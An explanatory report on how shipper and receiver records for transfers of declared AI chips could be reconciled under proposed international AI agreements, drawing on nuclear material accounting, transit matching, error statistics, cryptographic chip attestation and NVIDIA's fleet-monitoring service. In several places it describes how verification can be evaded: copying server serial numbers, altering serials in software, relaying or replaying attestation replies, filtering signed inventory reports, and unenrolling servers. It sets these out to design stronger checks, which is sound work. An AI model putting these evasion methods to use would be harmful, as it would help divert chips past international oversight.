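# Reconciling shipper and receiver records for transfers of declared AI chips

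## Declared chips, transfers and material accounts

Shipper/receiver reconciliation compares the sender's record of what left its site with the recipient's record of what it found on arrival. Nuclear inspectors have compared such records for uranium and plutonium for decades. Several recent proposals for international agreements on AI would create a need for the same check. States would declare their AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run large AI models, and an international inspectorate would track those chips from site to site. No such agreement is in force, so practical experience comes from other fields, mostly nuclear accounting. The material on chips consists of draft texts, research papers and some lessons from difficulties with export control.

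### Why an agreement would count chips

AI chips are easier to inspect than the computations they run, because chips are physical objects that an inspector can count. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that governments can rule out covert, dangerous AI development if they can account for nearly all AI chips and confirm that those chips are occupied with permitted work. Governments have to count the chips first, because a violator would otherwise use chips that nobody is monitoring.

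The number of chips matters because total computation is roughly chips multiplied by time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty, with commentary, that would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The commentary estimates that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would take about two years to reach the limit. If 1,600 H100s worked together as efficiently, they would take about a week. The draft would therefore require states to declare any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but would leave smaller sets alone provided that nobody pools them. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the requirement would not affect most hobbyists.

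One could instead look for the data centres. According to the draft's commentary, sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but it is unclear whether sites with 1,000 are, and those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Scher and Thiergart emphasize the chips themselves more. Developers are learning to spread one training run over several distant sites, which makes small sites matter more, and the supply chain for chips is narrow enough to monitor.

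Declaring a chip means telling the inspectorate that it exists, who holds it and where. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, would also have states declare each chip's technical specifications and unique identifier, along with the machines that make chips. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge chips, so declaring new chips looks manageable. The existing stock is harder to declare because millions of AI chips were already in use when they wrote, and they knew of no central effort to track them. Any opening declaration would therefore rely on company sales records and on what states choose to report.

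### The route from factory to data centre

A finished AI chip is a package that joins a processor to stacks of fast memory. Packages go onto boards, boards into servers and servers into racks. H100s often ship eight to a server, and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack-sized machine with 72 processors. A factory may therefore record 1,000 packages where a data centre records 125 servers for the same chips, and somebody has to convert one count into the other before comparing the records.

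The commercial route is more complicated than the physical one. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe three main channels in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Some customers buy directly from a chip designer such as Nvidia. Others buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE. The rest buy through distributors, which rarely sell to end customers and usually work with resellers. There are few major distributors but many resellers, which are mostly small and scattered around the world.

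Suppose a chip goes from a packaging plant to a server builder, then to a distributor's warehouse, a reseller's warehouse and finally a data centre. It has made four transfers and should have left eight records, one from the shipper and one from the receiver each time. It left the plant as a loose package and reached the data centre inside a server. A transfer here means a physical movement between two accountable sites. If a reseller buys and sells the server without handling it, the owner changes but the stock at each site stays the same.

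During a transfer, the chip is in no site's account from the time the sender deducts it from its stock until the receiver adds it. Technology doesn't help much during this period. One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to reply to a signal from a server at a known place, which limits how far away the chip can be. But Avellar and Grunewald point out that this works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network. The method would therefore miss a diversion during shipping.

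Baker's sketch of a chip agreement includes two rules relevant to transfers. The first allows chips suited to data centres only in factories, data centres, storage, destruction facilities or "time-limited" transit. Without the time limit, a holder could keep claiming that a missing chip was in transit. Baker also suggests that sites might have to keep chips for some minimum period before sending them on. Otherwise, whenever inspectors asked to see a particular chip, a warehouse operator could say that it had just left.

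### How an account works

The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, sets out the standard terms for nuclear material accounting in a glossary, IAEA (2022). The basic unit is the material balance area, a site or part of one where the operator can determine how much goes in and out in each transfer and can take stock of what is there when necessary. A data centre, server factory or warehouse would fit this definition well. The agency also has a catch-all area for small holders, which covers many minor locations in a state under a single account. A similar account might suit university laboratories with a few servers each.

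An account begins with a physical count. The operator then adds everything that enters and subtracts everything that leaves, and the running total is the book inventory. At the end of the period the operator counts again. The difference between the books and the count is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the opening physical count, X the sum of increases, Y the sum of decreases and PE the closing physical count. A positive result means that something is missing. With invented figures for two data centres, where the first ships chips to the second, the accounts might look like this:

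| | Site A (sender) | Site B (receiver) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opening count | 4,000 | 900 |
| Receipts | 1,200 | 498 |
| Shipments | 500 | 0 |
| Book inventory at close | 4,700 | 1,398 |
| Closing count | 4,697 | 1,398 |
| Material unaccounted for | 3 | 0 |

Sites A and B should together hold 6,100 chips, but they hold 6,095. Site A lost three of the five missing chips on its own premises, and its account shows the loss. The other two disappeared between the sites. Site A deducted 500 chips for the shipment and Site B added 498. Each account is consistent with its own site's paperwork, and Site B's balances perfectly. An inspector who audited both sites well but separately could miss those two chips, because they show up only when A's shipment is compared with B's receipt. In nuclear accounting, this gap of two is called the shipper/receiver difference.

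Increases and decreases include more than deliveries. In nuclear accounting, plutonium produced in a reactor counts as an increase, while accidental loss and measured waste count as decreases. The chip equivalents would be manufacture and destruction. Under the draft treaty, a broken chip counts as a working one until the draft's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, has arranged certification of its destruction. This prevents anyone from removing a chip from the accounts just by claiming it broke, but it also means that transfers of broken chips need the same records as transfers of working ones.

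### Items, bulk material and significant quantities

How much a discrepancy means depends on what the operator is accounting for. The IAEA distinguishes between material in item form and material in bulk form. Items are units that an operator can identify individually, such as fuel assemblies or labelled drums. Bulk material is a liquid, a gas, a powder, or a mass of small pellets that are not individually identified. Operators can count items, but they have to weigh, sample and analyse bulk material, and each of those steps introduces some error.

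In an area that handles only items, the IAEA expects material unaccounted for (MUF) to be zero, and any other figure indicates a problem that needs investigation. In a plant that handles material in bulk, it expects a nonzero figure even if everyone is honest. The agency's benchmark for the uncertainty in closing a balance (one standard deviation) ranges from 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant to 1% at a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. For a plant that separates 800 kg of plutonium in a period, 1% is 8 kg.

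Eight kilograms of plutonium is also one significant quantity, the approximate amount from which the IAEA can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For uranium, the figure is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 75 kg in uranium enriched to less than 20%. These amounts allow for material unavoidably lost in processing when making a bomb, so they differ from critical masses, the minimum amounts that sustain a chain reaction. Significant quantities are used to plan inspections, which traditionally aim to let inspectors conclude that nobody diverted one significant quantity or more from a facility over the accounting period. At the imaginary plutonium plant, ordinary measurement error is therefore as large as the diversion inspectors most want to detect.

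The biggest advantage that chip accounting would have over nuclear material accounting is that chips are in item form, so they can be counted in whole numbers. If the shipper lists 500 chips and the receiver lists 498, measurement error can't explain the difference. Either two chips are missing or somebody has made a mistake. The parties can also compare the chips one by one if each has an identity that both ends can read reliably.

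However, the advantage depends on counting the right item. If the parties count servers, a machine that left with eight processors and arrived with six is still one server at both ends. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, and the IAEA lists dummy fuel assemblies among the ways of hiding a diversion. A chip account would have to count individual processors, even when the shipping papers don't. It would also need its own significant quantity, because the 8 kg figure used in nuclear practice is based on the physics of a bomb. The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is the size above which a cluster must be declared, not the size of loss that an inspectorate should be able to detect.

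### How far the proposals specify the comparison

Most of the proposals would create the two records. They say much less about what happens when someone puts the records side by side.

Baker's appendix on chip accounts, which he presents as a hypothetical rather than a recommendation, addresses diversion in transit through inspections at declared sites and video surveillance. Inspectors would pick a random sample of identifiers that a site reportedly holds and ask to see those chips. This could reveal a theft in transit, but only if the register lists a chip under the receiver once the sender reports shipping it. If the chip is listed only after the receiver reports its arrival, a chip stolen on the way won't be on any site's list, so no sample can include it. Comparing dispatches with arrivals would show that the chip was missing, but the appendix doesn't describe such a comparison.

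Customs records offer a coarser check. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that governments search import and export data for unusual patterns, such as a region importing far more high-performance chips than its declared facilities need. Because this check relies on regional totals, it could reveal a large hidden build-up but not two chips missing from a shipment of 500.

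Other authors rely on a chain of custody, a continuous record of who has held each chip. Scher and Thiergart cover it in a single sentence, in which firms document the transfer and storage of components, alongside a register of owners and locations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds an incentive by making the latest holder in the chain responsible if a chip goes astray, and backs this up with random audits. The rule gives every company a reason to watch its customers, but it is least clear when the sender says that the chip left and the receiver says that it never came, because they may dispute which of them was the latest holder. The standard nuclear safeguards agreement addresses the equivalent case between states by ending safeguards in the exporting state only when the receiving state has assumed responsibility for the material.

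*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a central database of chip serial numbers, owners and transfers, starting at the point of manufacture. Inspectors would cross-check a register of chip production and sales against factory logs, customs papers and shipping documents. The paper's sections on registers and custody don't explain how to match the entries or how large a mismatch should cause concern.

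The draft treaty has the most detailed rules on the transfer itself. States would give 14 days' notice of any planned move of AI chips, domestic or international, and wait for the Coalition Technical Body's approval. Inspectors could watch the move. For an international transfer, both states would coordinate with that body "on routing, custody, and receipt". Under a separate article, the body would track new chips from fabrication until their installation in a declared cluster. But states need to update the register of clusters only every 90 days, so a chip could leave one site and fail to reach another well before either state's next update was due. The body may demand chain-of-custody records, but the two articles contain no rule for comparing the sender's records with the receiver's. Such a rule could plausibly go in the draft's annexes, which are not yet written and are meant to contain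 much of the technical detail.

The closest thing to a procedure comes from work on US export controls, outside the treaty literature. Avellar and Grunewald propose that an auditor, the exporter or the US Bureau of Industry and Security trace a random sample of chips through their paperwork. The reviewer would match the licence application against carrier tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's receiving reports, and check that the quantities received agree with the manifest. This amounts to a shipper/receiver comparison, though they don't call it that. They rate its effectiveness on its own as low, mainly because people can forge documents, and expect it to work only against evaders of low to moderate sophistication. They don't say how long a delivery may stay unmatched, or what the reviewer should do when the quantities disagree.

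None of the register and transfer provisions sets a deadline for the receiver's record, a threshold above which a difference calls for an explanation, or a procedure for deciding which party is wrong. The IAEA does at least have a routine for finding mismatches, called transit matching. Its staff pair each reported shipment, within a state or across borders, with the corresponding receipt. Twice a year they send states the results and request further information where needed.

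## How nuclear accountancy compares shipper and receiver figures

Transit matching depends on both parties recording a transfer by the same rules. Those rules come from the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model for the agreements under which states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections. Under paragraph 114, the shipper/receiver difference is the gap between how much the sending area states a batch contains and how much the receiving area measures in it. A batch is a portion of material that operators account for as one unit, such as a drum of powder, a fuel assembly or a group of similar items.

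Under the definition, the shipper only has to state a quantity, but the receiver has to measure what arrives. If the receiver instead copies the figure from the delivery papers, it will report no difference, however much is missing.

### How the difference relates to material unaccounted for

The shipper/receiver difference is the difference between two sites' figures for a batch that moves from one to the other, whereas material unaccounted for (MUF) arises within one site. The IAEA (2016) separates the two in a guide for states on reporting and gives an example with both. A site starts with 100 kg and records a delivery at the shipper's figure of 50 kg, so its book inventory is 150 kg. It then measures the delivery and finds 52 kg. The difference is the shipper's value minus the receiver's, or −2 kg, and subtracting it raises the book inventory to 152 kg. The closing count is also 152 kg,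 so MUF is zero.

If SRD stands for the sum of these differences over the period, the balance becomes:

MUF = (PB + X − Y − SRD) − PE

Without the adjustment, the site would appear to have 2 kg more material than its books showed. Its staff might then search their own plant for the cause, even though the difference was between the supplier's figure and theirs.

In the previous section's example of two imaginary data centres, Site B entered the 498 chips it counted. Under the nuclear rule, it would have entered Site A's figure of 500 and then a difference of 2. Its book inventory would still have closed at 1,398 and its MUF would still have been zero, but its records would have listed the two missing chips on a separate line.

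### One shipment through the books

Suppose a plant sends a container holding more than one "effective kilogram" of plutonium oxide powder to a plant in another state. For plutonium, an effective kilogram equals one ordinary kilogram. The exporting state has to tell the IAEA about a shipment of this size in advance. The state normally gives notice at least two weeks before the material is prepared for shipping. The notice covers the expected quantity, the destination, the approximate dates of dispatch and arrival, and the point at which the other state takes responsibility. Inspectors can use the time to measure the material and seal the container, but under the IAEA's model agreement they can't delay the transfer. The draft AI treaty, by contrast, would require its inspectorate's approval before chips could move.

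The shipper weighs the powder, takes a sample and has a laboratory determine how much of it is plutonium. If 11.34 kg of powder is 88.2% plutonium, the batch contains about 10.000 kg of plutonium. The oxygen in the powder isn't counted. The shipper deducts 10.000 kg from its account on the day it gives up the container.

The shipper's state then sends the IAEA an inventory change report, which lists increases and decreases by batch. For each batch, it gives the quantity, the date, and the areas that sent and will receive it. The report is due within 30 days after the end of the month in which the change happened, and the receiving state must file its own report under the same rule. If a container leaves on 2 March and arrives on 1 April, the first report is due by 30 April and the second by 30 May. The IAEA might therefore wait almost three months after dispatch before it could call the second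 report late. In the European Union, the European Commission's *Guidelines for the application of Regulation (Euratom) No 302/2005* (2005) gave operators only 15 days after the end of the month, but those reports went to the Commission, which then forwarded them to the IAEA.

The two states must agree on when responsibility for material in transit passes from one to the other, which can be no later than its arrival at the destination. Countries along the route don't become responsible just because the material crosses their territory. If an unusual incident suggests a loss, or there is a significant delay, the responsible state must send a special report without waiting for the monthly deadline. This reporting rule is the nearest nuclear equivalent to Baker's "time-limited" transit for chips, although the model agreement doesn't define how long a delay must be to count as significant.

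When the container arrives, the receiver enters the shipper's figure of 10.000 kg, even if it intends to measure the powder itself. Suppose it later does so and finds 9.960 kg. It leaves the original receipt alone and adds a separate entry for the difference:

| Event | Shipper's account | Receiver's account |
|---|---:|---:|
| Container leaves | −10.000 kg | no entry |
| Container arrives | no entry | +10.000 kg |
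| Receiver measures the powder | no entry | −0.040 kg |
| Net change | −10.000 kg | +9.960 kg |

The last adjustment is dated the day the receiver established the difference. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), the adjustment makes the IAEA's version of the receiver's account match the receiver's own books.

The model agreement distinguishes adjustments like this one from corrections. A correction fixes an identified mistake or improves an earlier measurement, and in the IAEA's own system it replaces the old entry. An adjustment is a separate entry that leaves the old one unchanged. If the receiver could change 10.000 kg to 9.960 kg, its account would look as if the shipper had also reported 9.960 kg. The separate entry also shows inspectors that there is a shipper/receiver difference, and the agreement lets them use routine inspections to check the possible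 causes of such differences.

The biggest weakness in this procedure is probably the delay before the receiver's measurement. The IAEA accepts in its reporting guide that a receiver may measure a batch months or years after reporting its arrival. Until then, the receiver's books contain a quantity that only the shipper has measured.

A code beside each weight shows whether the reporting site determined the weight itself. "N" marks a weight that another site determined and the reporting site is listing for the first time, and "L" marks one that it is repeating. "M" and "T", in the same order, are the codes for weights that the reporting site determined itself. A receiver that measures a batch and finds no difference has to change the code to "M", because otherwise its report would look the same as one from a receiver that never opened the container.

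### What transit matching can find

When the IAEA compares the reports, it looks for shipments that no receiving state has declared and receipts that no shipping state has declared. Software can pair the entries if both reports give the same batch name and amount. Recording receipts at the shipper's value makes pairing easier, because an honest receiver's first entry should then match the shipper's to the gram.

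However, if the container had arrived with only 9 kg in it, both reports would still have listed 10.000 kg, and the software would have matched them. An inspectorate needs both transit matching and the receiver's measurements, because matching can reveal that a whole consignment has gone missing or that one state has failed to report, but a shortage inside a delivered container only appears once the receiver measures the contents.

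Many mismatches have mundane causes. One of the IAEA's reporting formats allows 16 characters for a batch name and another allows only 8. Some states write batch names in Cyrillic while their trading partners use Latin letters, so IAEA staff have to match the entries by hand. A site may name a batch after its shipping container, and another site may later reuse both the container and the name. The hardest cases seem to arise when a receiver combines material from two suppliers into one new batch, because neither its name nor its quantity matches anything a shipper reported. Staff then have to work out which batches went into it. The IAEA asks receivers to avoid combining material this way and to report the shipper's batch name alongside any new one.

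The IAEA also leaves small transactions out of the statements it sends to states. Under limits it set out in a 1985 letter, these include transfers of up to 16 g of plutonium or 20 kg of natural uranium, though both states must still report them. The limits apply to the size of the whole transaction, not the gap between the two figures, so a 16 g shortage in a 10 kg shipment isn't exempt.

When a transfer remains unmatched, the state's nuclear authority looks for the cause by checking its database and the operators' records and talking to the accounting staff. The IAEA prefers to get an answer early enough to settle the matter before its next statement. Statements come out twice a year, so an unmatched transfer could easily stay open for months.

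### How much of a difference measurement error can explain

The receiver in the example found 40 g less plutonium than the shipper had stated. To judge whether this matters, an inspector has to know how precise the two measurements were. Let T be the true quantity that left, L the quantity lost on the way, and e the error in each measurement:

S = T + e<sub>S</sub>

R = T − L + e<sub>R</sub>

D = S − R = L + e<sub>S</sub> − e<sub>R</sub>

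S is the shipper's figure, R the receiver's, and D the shipper/receiver difference. If nothing was lost, D consists entirely of measurement error. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation of D, a measure of how widely it would vary between honest shipments, is:

σ<sub>D</sub> = √(σ<sub>S</sub>² + σ<sub>R</sub>²)

The uncertainties add up although the figures are subtracted, because an error at either end can widen the gap. Suppose that the shipper's standard deviation is 0.020 kg and the receiver's is 0.030 kg. Then:

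D = 10.000 − 9.960 = 0.040 kg

σ<sub>D</sub> = √(0.020² + 0.030²) = √0.0013 ≈ 0.036 kg

The difference is about 1.1 standard deviations, which is unremarkable. If the errors follow a normal distribution, more than a quarter of honestly reported shipments would show a difference at least this large in either direction.

However, the result is weak evidence that nobody took anything. The range within two standard deviations of 0.040 kg runs from a gain of about 0.032 kg to a loss of about 0.112 kg. These readings would also have been ordinary if someone had removed 50 g on the way. The IAEA's glossary lists "diversion into SRD" as a method of concealment in which the diverter takes material from a transfer and relies on measurement uncertainty to cover the loss. IAEA analysts look for it by testing the shipper/receiver difference against its standard deviation, and the limit they choose determines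 how many shipments they will have to investigate even though nothing was taken.

The accuracy of the formula's result depends on the figures that go into it, and measurement error comes in two forms. Random error changes with each repeated measurement, because of things like small variations between samples or the limited time for which an instrument counts radiation. Some readings are too high and others too low, so averaging several brings the result closer to the truth. Systematic error stays the same over a series of measurements, as when a badly calibrated scale reads 10 g too high every time.

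Suppose that the receiver's 0.030 kg consists of 0.024 kg of random error and 0.018 kg of systematic error, which combine in the same way as the errors of the two sites (√(0.024² + 0.018²) = 0.030). If the receiver averages nine repetitions of the whole measurement, the random error falls by a factor of three to 0.008 kg. The total falls only to about 0.020 kg, and no number of repetitions will bring it below 0.018 kg. To reduce the systematic error, the laboratory would have to measure a reference material of known composition and correct for the error it finds, and even then some unknown error would remain. Systematic error is also more troublesome over a long series of shipments because it pushes every difference in the same direction.

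Independence is a stronger assumption than it looks. If both laboratories calibrate their instruments against the same faulty standard, both figures will be wrong in the same direction, and part of the error will cancel out when the inspector subtracts one from the other. The full formula allows for this with a correlation ρ between the two errors:

σ<sub>D</sub> = √(σ<sub>S</sub>² + σ<sub>R</sub>² − 2ρσ<sub>S</sub>σ<sub>R</sub>)

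With a correlation of 0.5, σ<sub>D</sub> would be about 0.026 kg, and the same 40 g difference would be 1.5 standard deviations. An inspector who wrongly assumed the errors were independent would underestimate the significance of that difference. Comparing the two sites' figures still couldn't reveal an error that both sites make.

### Fuel assemblies and other countable items

Powder is a hard case because the receiver can weigh and sample it again. A fuel assembly is a bundle of metal rods filled with uranium pellets, and the reactor operator who receives one can't repeat the factory's analysis without taking it apart. So operators commonly count the assemblies, compare their identification numbers with the papers, check that the assemblies and any seals are intact, and accept the factory's figure for the uranium inside. In their reports, they mark the weight with the code "N" on arrival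 and "L" afterwards.

Since the receiver hasn't measured the uranium, the shipper's and receiver's figures are the same, and the difference in mass is necessarily zero. That zero is not evidence of what the assemblies contain. The useful evidence is that the right number of assemblies arrived, with the right identities, and that nobody has opened them.

Inspectors can check an assembly's contents without taking it apart by measuring the radiation it gives off or, for spent fuel in a storage pool, by looking for a characteristic blue glow in the water. The IAEA calls it a gross defect when all or most of the declared material is missing from an item, as in a dummy assembly, and a partial defect when some of it is still there, as in an assembly with a few fuel rods swapped for steel ones. An assembly with a partial defect could keep its original number and pass an item count.

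Operators sometimes exchange rods for legitimate reasons. Some sites then have to report the change with two entries, one closing the old batch and one opening the new one, so that inspectors can follow the material even though the site's total hasn't changed. Without these entries, the shipper's figure would stay attached to an assembly whose contents had changed.

People copy numbers wrongly even when no measurement is involved. The IAEA's reporting guide shows how to report the receipt of a single irradiated assembly, first as a list of data and then as the line of code that the state would send. The list gives 163,257 g of uranium, of which 1,306 g is fissile, but the line of code gives 163,275 g and 1,396 g. These look like typing mistakes, which the IAEA excludes from its definition of measurement error, so σ<sub>D</sub> does not account for them. The two records would still match on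 the assembly's number but not on the weights.

### What would carry over to chips

No inspectorate has tried these rules on chips, but most of the bookkeeping should carry over because it doesn't depend on what is being shipped. The two parties would report separately, and each report would name the other party and identify the consignment in the same way. The receiver would enter the sender's figure of 500 chips and record a difference of 2. It would not be allowed to change the receipt to 498. Because each chip can be identified individually, the receiver could also say which two were missing, which a plutonium plant can't do for its missing 40 g.

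The codes that show who determined a figure also look worth copying. Data centres will presumably receive an electronic list with each delivery, and importing that list into an inventory system is much easier than checking several thousand processors. A data centre that only imported the list would match the sender's records perfectly even if some of the crates were empty. The agreement would need to distinguish between identities the receiver read from the chips and identities it copied from the sender's file, and only those read from the chips should count as a receiver's record.

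Fuel factories sometimes divide their site into three accounting areas. The first receives deliveries, and all shipper/receiver differences arise there. Processing takes place in the second, where any MUF arises, and the third stores finished items. A server factory could do the same with its loading dock, assembly line and warehouse. If a chip went missing, its owner would at least know whether it had failed to arrive or had disappeared during assembly.

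Chip transfers could have reporting deadlines too, but the nuclear ones are far too long. In the earlier example, the second report could arrive 89 days after dispatch. By the draft treaty's figures, 1,600 H100s could reach the training limit in about a week, so a diverter could break the limit several times before the receiver's report was late. A data centre can also count chips when it unpacks them, while a plutonium plant may need a laboratory, or may have to process the material, before it can measure it properly. An agreement could therefore set a deadline of a few days for the count itself, although the nuclear rules set no such deadline for the receiver's measurement.

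Most of the statistics of mass measurement wouldn't apply to chips, because a correct count has no standard deviation. Several other innocent explanations for a discrepancy don't apply either. Some plutonium decays in storage, and nuclear accounts need special entries for rounding, but chips don't decay and are counted in whole numbers. The remaining explanations are loss, theft, false reporting and clerical error. Clerical error may well be the most common, but staff can usually resolve it by looking at the chip again.

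Measurement error could return if an agreement kept its accounts in measured computing power, because two sites might test the same chip and get slightly different results due to cooling, software or settings. Counting chips and converting the total into H100-equivalents, using one fixed value for each model, would be simpler. The shipper and receiver would then apply the same conversion, so any difference between their totals would come from the chips they recorded.

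## What identifies a chip at each end of a transfer

A receiver's record adds nothing to the sender's unless someone at the receiving site identifies the chips independently. That person needs to find an identifier that matches an entry on the sender's list and have reason to believe the identifier belongs to the object carrying it. The first is usually easier than the second, because copying or moving a serial number is far easier than making a working AI chip.

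### Labels and serial numbers

The quickest check is to scan the label on the outside of the box. A match shows that a box with the right label arrived. The scan can catch honest mistakes, such as a pallet sent to the wrong site, but it does not show what is inside the box.

Opening the box and reading the serial number on the server's sticker is a little better, because the receiver at least sees something that looks like a server. But people can remove stickers and print new ones. The Edge Malaysia (2025) carried a report that some customers of the server builder Super Micro had copied the serial numbers of servers they bought and attached them to other servers. Five people involved in smuggling Nvidia chips said they had so far evaded detection during Super Micro's inspections.

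No two servers should share a serial number, but a register would reveal a duplicate only if someone reported both servers. A smuggler would report the decoy and not the server that had gone abroad.

The receiver can also switch the server on and read the serial number through its software. This rules out empty cases and non-working copies. But the receiver controls the computer that runs the software, and according to the same report, smugglers sometimes altered the serial numbers in the servers' operating systems.

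How much an electronic reading proves depends on whom the inspectorate distrusts. An honest receiver has no reason to tamper with its own operating system, so the reading is fairly good evidence that the sender delivered what it listed, but it is weak evidence if the receiver might be diverting chips itself.

### How a chip proves its identity

Attestation relies on a private key that stays inside the chip instead of a number that software reports. Each chip gets its own private key at manufacture, along with a mathematically linked public key. The maker puts the public key in a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip. A chain of further certificates links this certificate to the maker's root certificate, which the verifier (whoever is checking the chip) already trusts. NVIDIA offers the certificates for its products through a public web service called Device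 Identity Services.

To check a chip, the verifier sends it a nonce, a random number for one-time use. The chip measures its firmware, the built-in software that operates it, and signs the measurements together with the nonce:

s = Sign(k, N, M)

Here k is the private key, N the nonce, M the measurements and s the signature. The verifier then uses the public key K to test whether the signature fits:

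Verify(K, N, M, s) = true or false

Anyone with K can run this test, but only a holder of k can produce a signature that passes. A recording of an earlier reply fails because it contains the wrong nonce. If the nonce is a random 256-bit number, the verifier will practically never send the same one twice.

The verifier also has to check the certificate and the firmware. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a reference page for the company's verification software, lists the results the software returns for each graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of AI chip NVIDIA makes. These results show whether the reply contained the right nonce, whether the signature was valid and whether any certificate in the chain had expired. The software also compares the firmware measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. Its output includes the hardware model and an identifier for the individual device, which an inspectorate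 would compare with the sender's list.

Last, the verifier asks an online service whether the certificate has been revoked. A certificate that was sound when the maker issued it may no longer deserve trust, for example because someone has extracted the chip's private key. The verifier's request has its own nonce, so nobody can replay an answer from before the revocation.

The nonce should come from the inspectorate, and the attestation record should include when the inspectorate issued it. A receiver that chose its own nonces could collect many signed replies on the day of delivery, send the chips elsewhere and submit the replies one at a time over the following months.

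### What a valid reply leaves open

If every check passes, something holding the chip's private key was switched on and reachable after the verifier sent the nonce. As long as the key has never left the chip, the chip itself sent the reply. Nobody can produce such a reply by moving a sticker or editing an operating system. One chip also can't stand in for two, because each has its own key.

The reply doesn't show where the chip is. A receiver could install an ordinary computer that forwards each challenge to a chip in another country and passes back the reply, and the signature would still be valid. Timing limits this trick. If a reply arrives t seconds after the challenge, the chip can't be further away than:

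d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply within 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 km. The true distance is usually much shorter, since signals travel more slowly through cables and the chip needs time to sign. Forwarding only adds delay, so it can make a nearby chip look distant but can't make a distant one look near.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research centre, that NVIDIA's own location check is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would usually be enough to identify the country, but an account of transfers between sites also needs to distinguish between two warehouses in the same city, which the check couldn't do.

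An inspector in the room could get a more reliable answer by disconnecting the server from outside networks and sending the challenge from a laptop. A video call is a poor substitute because, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the people on site could stage the scene or fake the video with AI.

Attestation also depends on the security of the maker's signing key. Anyone who obtained that key could issue certificates for chips that don't exist and simulate them in software, and the simulated chips would pass attestation. An inspectorate that ran its own verifier would still depend on the maker. Intel has a service that can check NVIDIA's GPUs with a locally installed verifier, for example, but it still relies on NVIDIA for firmware reference values and certificate status. Because NVIDIA is a US company, other states might worry that the US government could press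 it to revoke the certificates of properly declared chips.

Makers could partly remedy this by giving the inspectorate each chip's public key at the factory. The inspectorate could compare the number of keys with the factory's output, and a certificate forged later would contain a key not on its list. The inspectorate could also keep recognising a chip after the maker had revoked its certificate, though it would then have to judge whether the revocation was justified.

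Chips can't sign anything while they are switched off, and nobody would normally unpack them in the warehouses between factory and data centre. A workable arrangement might be for the server builder to create an attestation record during final testing and then seal the crate, for the warehouses to check the seal, and for the data centre to create a second record after installation. If a chip went missing, the seal checks would help show on which leg of the journey it disappeared.

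### NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring software

The closest thing to such a system in commercial use is probably Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service from NVIDIA. When NVIDIA first announced the service, it described it as optional and said its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server to send data to NVIDIA's cloud service. In its introduction to the finished product, NVIDIA describes the agent as read-only, meaning it collects data but doesn't change the server's configuration. The service attests supported GPUs daily or on demand.

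NVIDIA's *Get inventory report* lists what the service can report about each server. The fields include:

- the number and model of its GPUs, with their identifiers
- serial numbers and an identifier for the server itself
- network addresses and an estimated latitude and longitude
- the result and time of the last integrity check
- the dates on which the server joined the service and left it.

PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* describes a GPU's location as an estimate based on communication delays, about as accurate as one based on an internet address.

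Some of these fields are stronger evidence than others. The integrity check rests on a signature from the GPU. The server's identifier isn't among the attestation results in *GPU Claims*, so it presumably comes from software on the operator's machine, and an inspectorate should give it no more weight than any other electronic reading. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* explains that users create the "compute zones" shown in the report and assign servers to them, so a zone is closer to a figure copied from the delivery papers than to a measurement of location.

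According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on the Blackwell generation and newer. It monitors the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100, but does not attest it. The limit appears to be in the service rather than the hardware, because *GPU Claims* lists Hopper among the designs that NVIDIA's verification software accepts. Still, an agreement that adopted Fleet Intelligence unchanged would have only electronic serial numbers to identify a large part of the existing stock.

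Customers can download a signed inventory report from NVIDIA, whose *Reports* recommends it for audits and supply-chain checks. The signature proves that the service produced the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file is complete. Users can filter a report by zone, group or tag before downloading it, so an operator could presumably hand over a genuine signed report that leaves out a room full of servers. An inspectorate would be safer getting the unfiltered data directly from NVIDIA.

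A sample report in NVIDIA's documentation gives a count of four GPUs but lists only two identifiers, and it shows the status "Verified" next to a failed attestation. These are placeholder values and real reports presumably look different, but an inspectorate's software should still check the count against the list of identifiers and read the individual results.

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is at most a few percent of the world's AI chips, since millions were already in use in 2024. NVIDIA also said it would require the service for "neoclouds" (firms that mainly rent out AI computing power) outside the United States, but it gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that computing providers in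 Southeast Asia already had to register with the service to become official NVIDIA partners.

Operators can also stop a server from reporting. NVIDIA's *Usage* gives a single command that removes the server's credentials, after which its agent sends nothing until someone enrols the server again. NVIDIA suggests using the command when retiring a machine or fixing a login problem, so a server that stops reporting is not proof of diversion. An agreement would need to require the operator to explain within a certain time why the server stopped reporting.

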